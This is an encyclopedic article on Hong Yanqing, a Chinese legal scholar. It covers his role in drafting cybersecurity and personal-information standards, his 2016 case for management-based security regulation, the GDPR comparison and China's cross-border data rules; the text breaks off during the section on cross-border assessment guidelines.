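# Hong Yanqing: Chinese scholar of cybersecurity and data law

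## Career and the institutions he has worked in

Hong Yanqing (洪延青) is a Chinese legal scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity and data protection law. He previously worked at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's regulator for the internet, online content and data, and he has led work on national standards for protecting personal data. This experience makes his writing a useful way into Chinese thinking about data regulation, though he is not a detached observer, because he helped write some of the rules he explains. His main work includes a 2016 article on companies' security duties, a national standard on personal information, and later positions on cross-border data and artificial intelligence (AI).

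### Education and posts

Most public information about Hong's career comes from a single short biography. Versions of it appear on web pages of the World Economic Forum (*Hong Yanqing*) and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium (*Yanqing HONG*), and a third comes from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The versions share whole sentences and even a misspelling ("cross-boarder data flow"), so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hong may well have supplied the text himself. None of the versions is dated.

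Hong earned his doctorate in law at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. The year of the degree and the title and subject of his thesis are unknown. Before joining Peking University, he worked on international cooperation and cybersecurity at the CAC. The doctorate presumably came before the CAC post, but the biography does not give the order. It also omits his rank, department and years at the regulator, so it is unclear how closely he was involved in any particular decision there.

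Hong was a senior fellow at Peking University's Law and Development Institute. VUB still lists that post, while the World Economic Forum and the ITU place him at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The Forum's biography introduces him as a member of the Beijing Institute of Technology's law school, but then describes his CAC work as coming "before joining Peking University", a post it never otherwise mentions. Evidently someone updated only the first line. This suggests that he worked first at the CAC, then at Peking University and then at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and that the VUB page is out of date.

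He had made the second move, to the Beijing Institute of Technology, by May 2023, when he gave it as his affiliation in *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* ("New developments in data security and personal information protection in the mainland"), a set of slides on the website of Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (Hong, 2023). The exact year of the move is unknown.

Sources differ on his rank at Beijing Institute of Technology. The World Economic Forum's page calls him "Professor" in the heading and "Associate Professor" in the text below, and the ITU calls him "Professor". The best evidence is the university's news item of 27 March 2024, *BIT professor elected as national expert of IEC/SMB AI Governance Special Working*, which describes him as a professor at its School of Law. An employer's description should outweigh an undated profile, although university news in English sometimes uses "professor" loosely.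 A promotion from associate to full professor would explain the mismatch, but there is no date for one. The news item is also the latest dated confirmation of his post.

Beijing Institute of Technology began teaching undergraduate law in 1994 and formally set up its law school in 2008, according to *school of law*, a page on the university's research portal. The school now awards law degrees up to the doctorate and describes its training as "law + technology". Hong's subject fits that description well, since much of it consists of turning legal duties into requirements engineers can carry out.

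### International dialogues and public writing

The biography names one diplomatic forum in which Hong regularly takes part, the China-EU Digital Economy and Cybersecurity Expert Working Group. The CAC, his former employer, organises it jointly with DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital policy. International cooperation was part of his job at the CAC. The biography otherwise mentions only "bilateral or multilateral dialogues", without meetings, dates or positions, so it shows that he had access to these talks but not what he argued in them.

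His role at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has better documentation. The IEC develops international standards for electrical and electronic technology, and at the end of 2023 the board that manages its standards work set up a special group on AI governance, ahG96. In March 2024 the Beijing Institute of Technology announced that Hong had won election to the group as a national expert, the only one from China in that round. The group's tasks include:

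- summarising the technical results of AI seminars;
- coordinating standards work on AI and digital transformation;
- proposing which areas of AI governance the board should put first.

These planning tasks give members some influence over which standards the IEC takes up, but the group does not write technical requirements for AI systems.

Hong also explains mainland law to people outside the mainland system. Hong Kong has its own privacy statute and regulator, and the 2023 slides explain the mainland's laws, standards and enforcement from the beginning. The last slide lists a public account, 网安寻路人 (roughly, "one who seeks a path in cybersecurity").

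### The CAC and the three data laws

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a state body, took its present form in 2014. Its staff also make up the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that serves the Party leadership's commission on internet policy. The CAC writes regulations, supervises online content, and reviews certain transfers of data out of the country. The Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also have powers to regulate data, and the CAC coordinates this work.

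Hong organizes Chinese data policy around three core values: security, development and use, and competition with other jurisdictions. Most of the law is in three statutes.

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, places security duties on network operators, defined as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. It defines cybersecurity in largely technical terms, as the measures that protect networks against attack, intrusion, interference, damage, unlawful use and accidents, and that preserve the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data. The law also wrote the graded protection system into statute. Under this system, operators sort their information systems into five levels and meet the security requirements for each. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised penalties and added a provision on AI.

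The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers both personal and non-personal data. It singles out "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest. Under the definition Hong reproduces, data is secure when it is effectively protected and lawfully used, and its holder can keep it that way. A company that uses data unlawfully can therefore have a data security problem even if no outsider has broken into its systems.

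The **Personal Information Protection Law**, in force since November 2021, is the nearest Chinese counterpart to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives individuals rights over information about them and sets conditions for collecting, using and sharing it. Its stated aims, in Article 1, are to protect individuals' interests and to promote the reasonable use of personal information. Chinese data law, the field Hong works in, likewise treats the use of data as a public good to encourage as well as a risk to contain.

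### TC260 and recommended standards

The statutes leave many details open. For example, an operator must take "necessary measures", but the Cybersecurity Law's definition does not list them. Much of the missing detail comes from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, through which Hong has done his drafting.

Hong describes the committee's structure in his slides. The national standards administration approved its creation in April 2002, and the CAC guides its work. It covers standards for security technology, mechanisms, services, management and evaluation. A 2016 document from the CAC's Party office made the committee the single channel for national cybersecurity standards, so all proposals and finished drafts pass through it before approval. That year the committee also set up a special working group on big data security, which took on standards for data security,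 cloud computing and other new technologies.

The committee's officers tie it closely to government. Its chairman, Zhao Zeliang, came from the CAC's Party office. The deputy chairs came from the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, the ministries of industry and of public security, the national cryptography administration and a state centre for testing information security. Hong counts 100 committee members and more than 650 member organisations, with a secretariat at the China Electronics Standardization Institute. A drafter therefore has to satisfy a wide membership as well as the agencies that will later enforce the law.

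A standard begins as a working draft, then goes through public comment, expert review and official approval before publication. Hong divides the committee's output on personal information into three classes: security requirements, implementation guides, and methods for testing and evaluation.

Most of these documents are recommended standards, which carry the prefix GB/T, for *guobiao* ("national standard") and *tuijian* ("recommended"). Under China's Standardization Law, companies must follow mandatory standards, which have the prefix GB alone, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. To punish a company that departs from a GB/T document, a regulator has to show that the company breached a law or regulation.

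The difference between mandatory and recommended standards matters in security assessments, the CAC's reviews of certain transfers of data out of China. The CAC considers, among other things, whether the foreign recipient's level of protection meets Chinese laws, administrative regulations and mandatory national standards. Hong reproduces this test in his slides, and it does not include recommended standards.

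Companies still have good reasons to follow recommended standards. A statute may require clear consent or proper protection of sensitive data without describing either, and a recommended standard supplies details that both companies and inspectors can use as a benchmark. If a regulator asks questions, a company can cite the standard it followed, where otherwise it might have to explain why its own method is just as good. Certification adds to the pressure because certifiers need a text to test against, and Hong identifies some of the standards for mobile apps as support for testing and certification.

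He presents the committee's work in general as support for putting the Personal Information Protection Law into effect, and matches current or proposed standards to its articles:

| Subject of the standard | Articles of the law it supports |
|---|---|
| Automated decision-making | 24 |
| Sensitive personal information | 28, 29, 30 and 62 |
| Personal information of minors | 31 |
| Certification for transfers abroad | 38 and 62 |
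| Personal information in AI applications | 62 |

Article 62 appears so often because it requires the CAC to coordinate further rules and standards, including special ones for small companies, sensitive information and new technologies such as AI. The legislature in effect left these questions to the regulator and the standards committee.

A standard can also precede a law. TC260 first issued the Personal Information Security Specification, GB/T 35273, in 2017, four years before the Personal Information Protection Law took effect. During those years, this non-binding document was among the most detailed official guidance on personal information available to companies in China. Hong led the committee's project on personal data protection.

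## The 2016 argument about companies' security duties

In 2016 Hong published an article in the Chinese journal *Global Law Review* (环球法律评论) about how the law should define companies' duty to secure their networks. The legislature was still drafting the Cybersecurity Law and had released a second draft for comment that July. Hong argued that the draft required companies to carry out a fixed list of security measures, when it should have required them to assess and manage their own risks. He called this alternative "management-based regulation" (以管理为基础的规制), a term he took from two American scholars. The article's author note lists no employer, so it is unclear whether he was working at the CAC at the time.

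He limits the argument to private companies. State bodies and state-owned enterprises have different duties, and some of the rules for them are secret.

### How a level becomes a checklist

Under both the existing rules and the draft, whoever ran a network was responsible for its security. The content of that responsibility came mainly from the graded protection system, which dates from 2007, according to the legal magazine ALB. An operator sets each system's level according to whom a breach would harm and how badly. The level also determines how closely the government supervises the system. Hong sets out the scheme as it stood in 2016:

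| Level | Harm if the system is damaged | Government supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some harm to individuals or organisations | None; the operator protects itself |
| 2 | Serious harm to individuals or organisations, or some harm to public order | Guidance |
| 3 | Serious harm to public order, or some harm to national security | Inspection at least once a year |
| 4 | Especially serious harm to public order, or serious harm to national security | Inspection at least every six months |
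| 5 | Especially serious harm to national security | Supervision by a designated body |

A national standard from 2008, GB/T 22239, set out a checklist for each level. It divided security into ten classes, five technical (such as network security) and five managerial (such as staffing). Each class contained control points, which were divided into individual requirements. One requirement was to monitor the network boundary for seven kinds of attack, including port scans, trojans and worms. In Hong's reading, an operator had done its duty if it met every requirement for its level. Government inspectors mainly checked that the listed measures were in place.

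Industries could add requirements to the list. State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, increased the number of technical requirements from 79 to 134 for its level-two systems and from 136 to 184 for its level-three systems. An operator could therefore go well beyond the national minimum, but State Grid did so by adding items to a checklist.

The 2008 document is only a recommended standard, but Hong treats it as compulsory because the draft law required operators to follow the graded protection system, which used the standard to define what each level involved.

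### Three complaints

Hong mainly objects that the system prescribes specific measures, most of them chosen because they worked in the past. He gives the example of the 2008 standard, which told operators to install anti-malware software and keep both the program and its library of known threats up to date. Traditional antivirus software compares code with that library, so it misses attacks that nobody has catalogued yet. Newer products look for unusual behaviour. Hong compares this to spotting an intruder with a forged pass in an office, who tries every door while employees walk straight to their own desks.

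Neither the standard nor the draft law gave companies a reason to buy the newer kind. A company could choose the cheaper product and truthfully report that it had complied. This account of the incentives is plausible, though Hong has no figures on what Chinese companies bought.

He also objects that the graded protection system is static. A risk assessment normally covers both how much harm an attack would do and how often attacks are likely to succeed, which depends on who is attacking and what weaknesses they can use. Graded protection covers only the harm, so two computer systems get the same level if breaches of them would be equally damaging, even if attackers probe one every day and ignore the other. Between official tests, an operator only has to keep the same measures running.

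As evidence, Hong cites 12306, the national railway's ticket website, which had a level-four rating and had cost a great deal to build, yet hackers stole its user database. Hong does not explain how the hackers got in, so a reader cannot tell whether a better risk assessment would have stopped them. Later in the article, he himself points out that a breach does not prove a company's defences useless, since even good defences can fail against a well-funded attacker.

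His remaining complaint is that the standards set only a minimum. All systems at the same level face the same basic requirements, whatever business they serve, so a company can meet every requirement and still have weaknesses of its own. For example, the American retailer Target treated a supplier as a trusted insider and asked it only for a user name and password. Hackers stole these from the supplier with a phishing email, entered Target's network, and planted software on its card readers, taking data on more than 100 million customers.

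Hong argues that Chinese standards had a similar weakness, because they relied on dividing networks into zones and guarding the boundaries. But the Target breach happened in the United States, whose approach to regulation he goes on to recommend, so it is better evidence against relying on boundaries than for American law.

Updating the standards more often would only partly help. A standard sums up existing practice, so it always comes after the technology it covers. Hong mentions two researchers who took remote control of a Jeep while American legislators were still proposing national security standards for connected cars. A published standard can also help attackers by showing them how a system is defended.

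### Three kinds of rule

To describe an alternative, Hong borrows a classification from American research on regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator steps in. A technology-based rule tells companies what to do, a performance-based rule tells them what result to achieve, and a management-based rule tells them how to plan. The differences are easiest to see in the antivirus case:

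| Kind of rule | What the regulator fixes | Applied to malicious software |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | The measure | Install antivirus software and keep its library up to date |
| Performance-based | The result | Keep infections below a set number, by any means |
| Management-based | The planning process | Assess which threats the company faces, choose defences to match, and review them as threats change |

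The technology-based example is the actual rule in the 2008 standard. The other two illustrate what a regulator could have written instead.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that technology-based rules work best when companies are alike and their technology is stable, because one solution then fits most of them. Performance-based rules require results that a regulator can measure easily. The case for management-based rules is strongest when companies differ widely and results are hard to measure.

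Hong argues that network security meets the last two conditions. A bank and a factory run different systems and face different attackers, and even companies in the same industry differ in size and resources. Results are hard to judge because a year without a breach may only mean that no serious hacker targeted the company. A rule capping infections would therefore reward luck as well as good security, and it would give companies a reason to look less hard for infections.

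Hong also argues that regulators usually treat a company as a "black box" and try to change its behaviour from outside, where they compete for attention with customers, suppliers and lenders. He cites a chapter by Coglianese and Nash, *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, which describes regulation that targets internal management directly. Hong hopes this would lead managers, many of whom regard security as a cost to keep down, to see it as part of running the business.

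### "Reasonable" and "appropriate" security

American laws on health records, banking and children's privacy require "reasonable" security, and European legislation requires "appropriate" measures. The Chinese draft had a similar phrase, "other necessary measures", but used it only to cover whatever the standards left out. In Hong's account, American and European legislators make the flexible word the main test and treat standards largely as guidance. They therefore do not have to keep rewriting the law as technology changes, and they can leave decisions to the companies, which know their own systems best.

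On its own, though, "reasonable" tells a company very little. Hong finds its meaning in the steps that a company has to take before it chooses its defences. One of his examples is Assembly Bill 83 in California, which would have required businesses to:

- identify the internal and external risks they could reasonably foresee;
- set up and maintain a security programme designed to protect personal information;
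- check regularly whether their safeguards were still adequate, and adjust them;
- reassess the safeguards after any major change in the business that affected security or privacy.

The EU's 2016 directive on network and information security similarly requires the organisations it covers to assess their risks and then take appropriate technical and organisational measures.

Hong's most elaborate model is the US Cybersecurity Act of 2012, a bill on critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would have assessed the risks in each sector and set mandatory performance requirements. Operators would then have designed their own security plans, reported on them every year and obtained third-party certification. Hong calls this typical management-based regulation, but under Coglianese and Lazer's definitions it is a mixture, because it also sets the results operators must achieve.

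When he wrote, the 2012 bill had failed, as he acknowledges, and the California bill had passed only the lower house. Both American bills are useful as drafting models, but they provide no evidence of how such rules work in practice.

### What Hong proposed

Hong gave the legislature two options. The more modest one would keep the checklist but make "other necessary measures" more specific. Industry bodies, companies and security firms would write voluntary standards and update them as threats changed. Regulators and courts would refer to these standards when deciding what measures were necessary, and the state would offer incentives such as reduced liability. Hong thought this would also help the security industry, since companies had little reason to buy anything that the official standards did not require.

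His more thorough option was to rewrite Articles 14 and 20 of the draft around four steps. Companies would assess their risks, set an internal security policy, carry it out, and regularly review and improve it. Mandatory national and industry standards would support this framework.

Hong says he firmly opposes abandoning the mandatory standards under either option, because they give every network a basic level of protection. He worries that companies will do no more than meet them.

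Some evidence supports combining the two approaches. Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, which Hong cites on other points, studied American data breaches from 2000 to 2010 and interviewed corporate security chiefs. He found that management-based and directive rules together prevented breaches substantially better than either kind alone. The directive rules he studied were state disclosure laws that in practice pushed companies towards particular safeguards, so they are only loosely comparable to China's much longer checklists.

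### The risk of paper plans

A company can write a risk plan as mechanically as it can complete a checklist. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may treat planning as a formality, or leave out hazards that would be expensive to fix and that an inspector is unlikely to notice. Their evidence includes American food safety rules, which require processors to identify hazards in production and plan how to control them.

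The US Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line inspectors had chosen was not running, so they could review only paperwork. Three years after the rules began, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department examined 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44.

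The rules may still have helped. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, although Coglianese and Lazer caution that the drop could have had other causes.

Hong asks how anyone can be sure that companies' plans are good enough if the companies write the plans and carry them out themselves. He suggests certification by third parties, as in the 2012 American bill. He also suggests that the chief executive or chief operating officer sign a personal statement that the company's risk assessment and security policy are effective, an idea he takes from a 1991 American banking law. He expects a company to take the work seriously once its top managers are personally responsible.

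These measures would do more for motivation than for competence, since an executive can sincerely sign a poor plan. Private certifiers have a reason to go easy on the companies that pay them, as Coglianese and Lazer point out in the article Hong relies on. The biggest gap in Hong's proposal is that he does not discuss whether Chinese regulators could judge the plans. Their inspectors were used to checking for listed measures, and deciding whether a company has understood its own risks takes different skills. Keeping the mandatory standards would fill part of this gap, since inspectors could at least enforce the minimum.

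Research on pollution also gives reason for caution about the more thorough option. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Hong wanted to make risk management the mainstay of network security, supported by standards.

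### Article 21 of the law as enacted

The legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, a few months after the article appeared, and did not adopt Hong's four steps. The main duty is in Article 21, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2018). Network operators must follow the graded protection system and:

- set internal security rules and name the people responsible for security;
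- take technical measures against viruses, attacks and intrusions;
- monitor network activity and keep logs for at least six months;
- classify data, back up important data and use encryption;
- meet any other duties in laws and administrative regulations.

This list is almost identical to the one in Article 20 of the draft that Hong had criticised. The duty to set internal rules comes closest to what he wanted, because it concerns management. But Article 21 does not require companies to base those rules on a risk assessment or to review them, and the person responsible need not be a senior executive. Article 10 still leaves "other necessary measures" undefined.

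Other articles contain more of his approach. Article 25 requires all network operators to prepare emergency response plans. Article 38 requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and transport networks, to assess their risks at least once a year and report the results and planned improvements to the authorities. Both duties were already in the draft, so they are not evidence that Hong influenced the law. For other companies, Article 17 only encourages the growth of risk assessment and certification services. The 2025 amendments moved the main duty to Article 23 but left its substance unchanged, as CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), shows.

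The standards behind the duty have changed more. A lawyer told ALB that the Ministry of Public Security published a draft regulation on the graded protection system in 2018, but had not issued a final version when revised standards took effect in December 2019. *等保 2.0 时代正式开启，网络安全新规全解析* (2019), by the accounting firm EY (安永), described a shift from passive to active defence, with more specific controls for continuous monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response. This shift partly addresses Hong's complaint about static measures.

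The new edition of the main standard, *GBT22239 2019* (2019), also adds requirements for cloud computing, mobile networks, connected devices and industrial control systems. It still sets out its requirements level by level. The revision took about four years and replaced an eleven-year-old list, which supports Hong's point that standards lag behind practice.

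## The Personal Information Security Specification

The Cybersecurity Law did not include Hong's 2016 proposals. He had far more influence on the Personal Information Security Specification (GB/T 35273), a recommended national standard on how organisations should collect, store, use and share personal information. China's standards authorities issued the first edition on 29 December 2017, and it took effect on 1 May 2018, according to Han Kun Law Offices' 2018 guide, *个人信息安全的“GSP”来了！* A revised edition replaced it in October 2020.

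### Hong's part in the drafting

The foreword to the 2020 edition lists Hong first among 46 main drafters. It also lists 15 participating organisations, without matching drafters to organisations. Seven are companies, including Tencent, Huawei and two Alibaba firms. The rest include Tsinghua University, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the standards institute that runs TC260's secretariat. Neither Peking University nor the Beijing Institute of Technology is on the list, so it is unclear in what capacity Hong took part.

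The evidence for Hong's role in the first edition comes from Samm Sacks, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. She was in contact with him in early 2018, and in CSIS's *China's Emerging Data Privacy System and GDPR* she calls him the lead drafter. His ITU biography describes him more broadly as the leader of TC260's whole standardisation project on personal data protection.

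Hong led the work on the standard, but some of the companies that would have to follow it helped to draft it. He told Sacks that the drafters had held several rounds of discussion with companies about the legal grounds for using data.

### What the standard requires

The Specification covers any information that can identify a particular person, alone or combined with other information, and any information that reflects a particular person's activities. Once a company knows who a customer is, the customer's location, call records and browsing history all count as personal information, even if a stranger could not identify the customer from them.

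The specification classes personal information as sensitive if its leak or misuse could endanger someone's safety or property, or could easily damage their reputation or health or expose them to discrimination. Examples in an appendix include bank details, medical records, fingerprints, contact lists and precise location.

A company normally needs consent before it collects personal information. Under the edition that Hong and the other drafters completed in 2020, people can consent passively, for example by staying in an area after learning that someone is collecting information there. Sensitive information requires explicit consent, which means a statement or a deliberate act, such as ticking a box or pressing "agree".

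Eleven exceptions allow a company to collect information without consent. Some cover national security, public safety and health, and criminal justice. Others cover legal duties, emergencies, contracts, news reporting, academic research and information that is already public. A company may also collect what it needs to keep a product secure and running, for example to find and fix faults.

Even with consent, a company may collect only the types of information that are directly connected with a function of the product, meaning that the function would not work without them. It may collect information automatically only as often as the function needs.

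The standard also separates a product's basic functions from its extended ones. Basic functions are what ordinary users mainly want from the product, judging by its name, marketing and app store description. The company's own view is not decisive, and "improving the service" or "developing new products" cannot be a basic function on its own.

A company may withhold a basic function from a user who refuses to provide the information that function needs. If the user refuses an extended function, the company must keep providing the basic ones at the same quality, and it may ask for consent at most once in 48 hours. The main text bans companies from bundling functions to obtain a single consent, while the detailed method for separating them is in an advisory appendix.

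Companies must also assess the risks their use of personal information poses to people, act on the results, and repeat the assessment after a major change in the business or a serious security incident. This is close to the management-based regulation that Hong recommended in 2016, but it is not clear evidence of his influence, because European law, the drafters' main model, contains a similar duty.

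### A map app as an example

The standard defines collection as gaining control of information. A company therefore does not collect a user's location if its map app calculates the route on the phone and never sends the location to the company. The standard gives offline navigation software as an example.

Many map apps send the user's location to a server, for example to route drivers around traffic. The company then needs explicit consent, because precise location is sensitive. Live directions cannot work without the location, so the company may withhold them from a user who does not consent. It may collect the location only as often as navigation requires, so tracking a phone all day would be hard to justify.

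The contact list is harder to justify because navigation works without it, so the company cannot require users to share it in order to use the app. The company could offer a separate feature for sharing a location with friends and ask for the contacts when the user first opens that feature. Contact lists are sensitive too, so the company would again need explicit consent, and it would still have to give users who refused directions as good as before.

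If the company later wanted to use people's journeys to sell advertising, it would normally need their explicit consent for the new purpose. The standard also advises companies to target advertisements using profiles based on groups of people rather than profiles built from one person's records.

### The comparison with European law

The Specification and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both began to apply in May 2018. In CSIS's *New China Data Privacy Standard Looks More Far-Reaching than GDPR*, written a few months earlier, Sacks judged the Chinese standard more onerous than the EU regulation. She pointed to its broad definition of sensitive information and its stricter rules on privacy notices and security testing. The standard also lacked the GDPR's "legitimate interests" provision, which allows a company to use data without consent for its own legitimate purposes,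 unless the individual's interests outweigh them.

Hong answered in a Chinese-language post, and Sacks set out his argument in her second article. He told her that the standard's idea of consent was "looser than the EU and more in line with the United States", because it allowed implied consent. He admitted that the 2017 edition did not use that term, but it required "explicit" consent only in certain cases. Sacks found support for his reading in the drafting history. An earlier draft had required explicit consent everywhere, and the drafters had removed the word "explicit" from some sections.

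Hong replied that the drafters had no power to add legitimate interests as a ground for collecting personal information, because the Cybersecurity Law allowed only consent. "We are not legislators", he said. They had instead put as much of the idea as they could into the exceptions, a task he compared to "dancing with shackles". He also argued that China's looser form of consent was cheaper and less risky for companies than legitimate interests, which a European company must be able to justify.

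The GDPR gives six legal bases for using personal data. Most have a rough counterpart in the Specification:

| Legal basis in the GDPR | Closest rule in the Specification |
|---|---|
| Consent, by a clear statement or act | Consent, which may be implied in some cases |
| A contract with the person | Exception for making and carrying out a contract at the person's request |
| A legal duty | Exception for legal duties, spelled out only since 2020 |
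| Someone's vital interests | Exception for protecting life, property and other major interests when consent is hard to get |
| A public task | Exceptions for national security, public safety and health, and criminal justice |
| Legitimate interests | No general equivalent; narrower exceptions for product security, news and academic research |

Hong had a good case on consent, but his exceptions were only a partial substitute for legitimate interests. They form a fixed list, and Inside Privacy's *China Issues New Personal Information Protection Standard* also describes their range as limited. A European shop might rely on legitimate interests to send an advertisement to an existing customer, while a Chinese shop would need consent under the Specification, though perhaps only implied consent. Neither system was stricter in every respect, because each gave companies some flexibility that the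 other did not.

The exceptions were also legally weak because the Cybersecurity Law did not contain them, so a non-binding standard was offering companies a way around a binding law. Sacks called this a legal grey zone and warned that the authorities enforcing the rules might not share the drafters' intentions. The legislature removed much of the problem in 2021, when the Personal Information Protection Law added other legal bases alongside consent, though not legitimate interests.

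The confusion continued after Sacks's second article. In June 2018, TechCentral.ie's *China's GDPR-inspired data privacy law is now in effect* reported her as saying that the standard went even further than the GDPR.

### The 2019 app campaign

In 2019 four government departments ran a campaign against apps that collected personal information unlawfully or excessively (Zhong Lun, *Cyber Security Annual Report*). By July, the authorities had ordered a group of widely used apps to correct their practices, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). Ten apps, including one from the Bank of China, had no privacy rules for users. Another 40, many from online financial platforms, had "serious issues" in how they collected data.

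The Specification was meant for regulators as well as companies, since its opening clause lists supervision by the authorities among its uses. DigiChina's *Public Security Ministry Aligns With Chinese Data Protection Regime in Draft Rules* reports that the Ministry of Public Security cited the Specification as an "indispensable" reference when it drafted its own guidelines on personal information.

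Zhu Min and Cai Kemeng, lawyers at Han Kun, wrote in 2019 that the Specification had in effect become "soft law", with an influence that few other recommended standards had. They saw draft data security rules published that year as partly an attempt to turn the Specification and a self-assessment guide for apps into binding regulation.

It is harder to tell how much the standard contributed to the campaign. An app with no privacy policy departs from the Specification but also breaks the Cybersecurity Law, which requires companies to publish their rules for collecting information. Hong's ITU biography does not mention him taking part in the campaign.

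### The 2020 revision

According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the drafters began revising the standard about six months after it took effect because they believed loopholes let companies collect too much personal information. TC260 released three drafts in 2019, the first on 30 January, and the final text on 6 March 2020.

Several additions dealt with practices common in apps. The ban on bundled consent was new, as were requirements to label personalised content clearly and to give users of news services a simple way to turn it off. Companies that built other firms' software into their apps had to check how those firms collected data. The drafters also raised the threshold at which organisations needed a full-time officer and department for protecting personal information, from handling the data of more than 500,000 people to more than a million.

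The revision also narrowed the exception for contracts. Sacks had pointed out in 2018 that companies might stretch it to cover someone merely signing up for a service. A note in the 2020 edition tells companies not to treat a privacy policy as a contract. Without that rule, a company could write any use of data into its policy and then argue that the "contract" made that use necessary.

On implied consent, however, Hong and his colleagues moved the other way, adding a definition of consent that expressly includes staying put or doing nothing. He had told Sacks that the 2017 edition already meant this.

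### The draft of June 2026

TC260 released another revision on 17 June 2026 for comment until 16 August, according to USITO (2026), an American technology trade group. The draft aligns the standard with the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

The draft would abandon implied consent. Silence and default settings would not count as consent, as Conventus Law explains in an article comparing the draft with the 2020 edition. Companies would have to decide on a legal basis before they start using information, and keep records to prove it. When they delete information, they would have to make it unrecoverable, including from backups.

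The draft would narrow the contract exception further. Zhou and Li (2026), in *China's New National Standard on Personal Information Security Specification*, explain that a company could rely on a contract only for data that its core purpose requires, which would exclude personalised advertising. The company would have to link each category of information to a specific contract term. The map app's owner could therefore use a contract to justify processing a destination, but not selling advertisements based on past journeys.

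*China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection* (Li and Zhou, 2026) identifies artificial intelligence as one of the main reasons for the revision. MLex's *China revises privacy standard with new AI, sensitive-data requirements* (2026) reports that the draft adds compliance requirements for AI developers.

It is unknown whether Hong worked on this draft. His ITU biography says that he "now leads" the committee's project on personal data, but it is undated, so it does not establish that he still led the project in 2026.

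### Companies and the state

The Specification applies to organisations of all kinds, but it restrains companies far more than the state. Under its exceptions for national security, public safety and criminal investigation, an organisation may collect personal information and pass it on without consent, and may refuse a person's request to see, correct or delete it. The exceptions do not require anyone to weigh the person's interests against the state's or to get approval from an independent body.

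Other rules require companies to collect information for the state's purposes. Sacks found that several early penalties under the Cybersecurity Law were for collecting too little information, for example by failing to check users' real identities or keep access logs. A company could face pressure under the Specification to minimise the data it holds and a penalty under the Cybersecurity Law for not holding enough.

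Critics later said much the same of the Personal Information Protection Law. The Benton Institute's *China Passes One of the World's Strictest Data Privacy Laws* says the law curbs technology companies but is unlikely to limit state surveillance. In *China data privacy law limits big tech, but has few rights protections*, Schaake compares it with the GDPR, whose main aim was to protect fundamental rights, and says people in China have very few such protections.

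Hong and his fellow drafters could not have solved this problem, since a recommended standard cannot limit the legal powers of the police. Hong was also one of 11 contributors to a guide for Chinese companies by 于, 许 and colleagues (2019), *欧盟 GDPR合规指引* ("Guide to complying with the EU's GDPR"). Its preface recalls how dangerous official records can be by describing a statue at Utrecht University, where Hong took his doctorate. The statue commemorates five students who burned the university's student records in December 1942 so that the German occupiers could not use them to find and kill Jewish students.

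## Data leaving China and the regulation of AI

The Specification deals mainly with how organisations handle personal information inside China. Hong has also worked for years on data leaving the country, and he covered both subjects in his May 2023 slides for Hong Kong's privacy commissioner. In the slides, he puts two dates beside his three core values of security, development and use, and competition abroad.

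Security came before development. The dates given are "2014 to the present" and "from 2022", which probably refer to security and development respectively. On development, Hong summarises the "Data Twenty Articles", a policy document that treats data as an asset companies can trade. It encourages trade in rights to use data but is cautious about sales of raw data. For example, a company might let a bank run queries on its records without handing them over.

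Hong does not explain "competition abroad" on the slide. His 2021 article on foreign police requests is a better guide to the phrase. In it, he argues that a country controls more data if it can attract more of it. Strict export rules may protect security while making it harder to attract data.

### The risks Hong sees

Hong lists four risks when data goes abroad, and adds national security as a separate one:

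- the foreign recipient may protect the data less well than the sender did;
- different laws apply once the data has left;
- Chinese regulators have no jurisdiction over the recipient;
- individuals find it hard to defend their rights.

The best argument for checking a transfer in advance is that it is hard to complain about a leak abroad. If a hotel in Shanghai sent its booking records to a head office overseas and someone there leaked them, a guest would have to complain in a foreign country, under foreign law, about a company that the CAC cannot inspect.

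In earlier slides, from September 2022, Hong points out that no country required all electronic data to stay within its borders. Most restricted particular kinds, such as health data in Australia, map data in South Korea and electronic payments in Turkey. His examples for China cover banking, insurance, credit records and transport. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the Chinese reviews also have wider aims. New America's *Beyond the Worst-Case Assumptions on China’s Cybersecurity Law* (2017) notes that they cover national security and vaguer concerns such as economic development, whereas the European Union treats data protection mainly as a matter of users' privacy.

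### Drafting the guidelines

Hong helped write the first detailed guidance on these reviews. He was deputy head of the task force for TC260's Guidelines for Data Cross-Border Transfer Security Assessment, according to New America and his undated World Economic Forum biography. In October 2017 he was also research director of Peking University's Internet Development Research Institute, so he had evidently left the CAC by then.

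TC260 published draft guidelines on security assessments for cross-border data flows on 27 May 2017 (Hunton Andrews Kurth, 2017). According to Inside Privacy's *New Proposed Standard Sheds Light on Cross-Border Security Assessment in China* (2017), they would be a voluntary standard supplementing a regulation the CAC was then drafting. They would apply to all network operators in China, including those with foreign investment, according to WilmerHale's *Cross-Border Data Flows Security Assessments in China* (2017).

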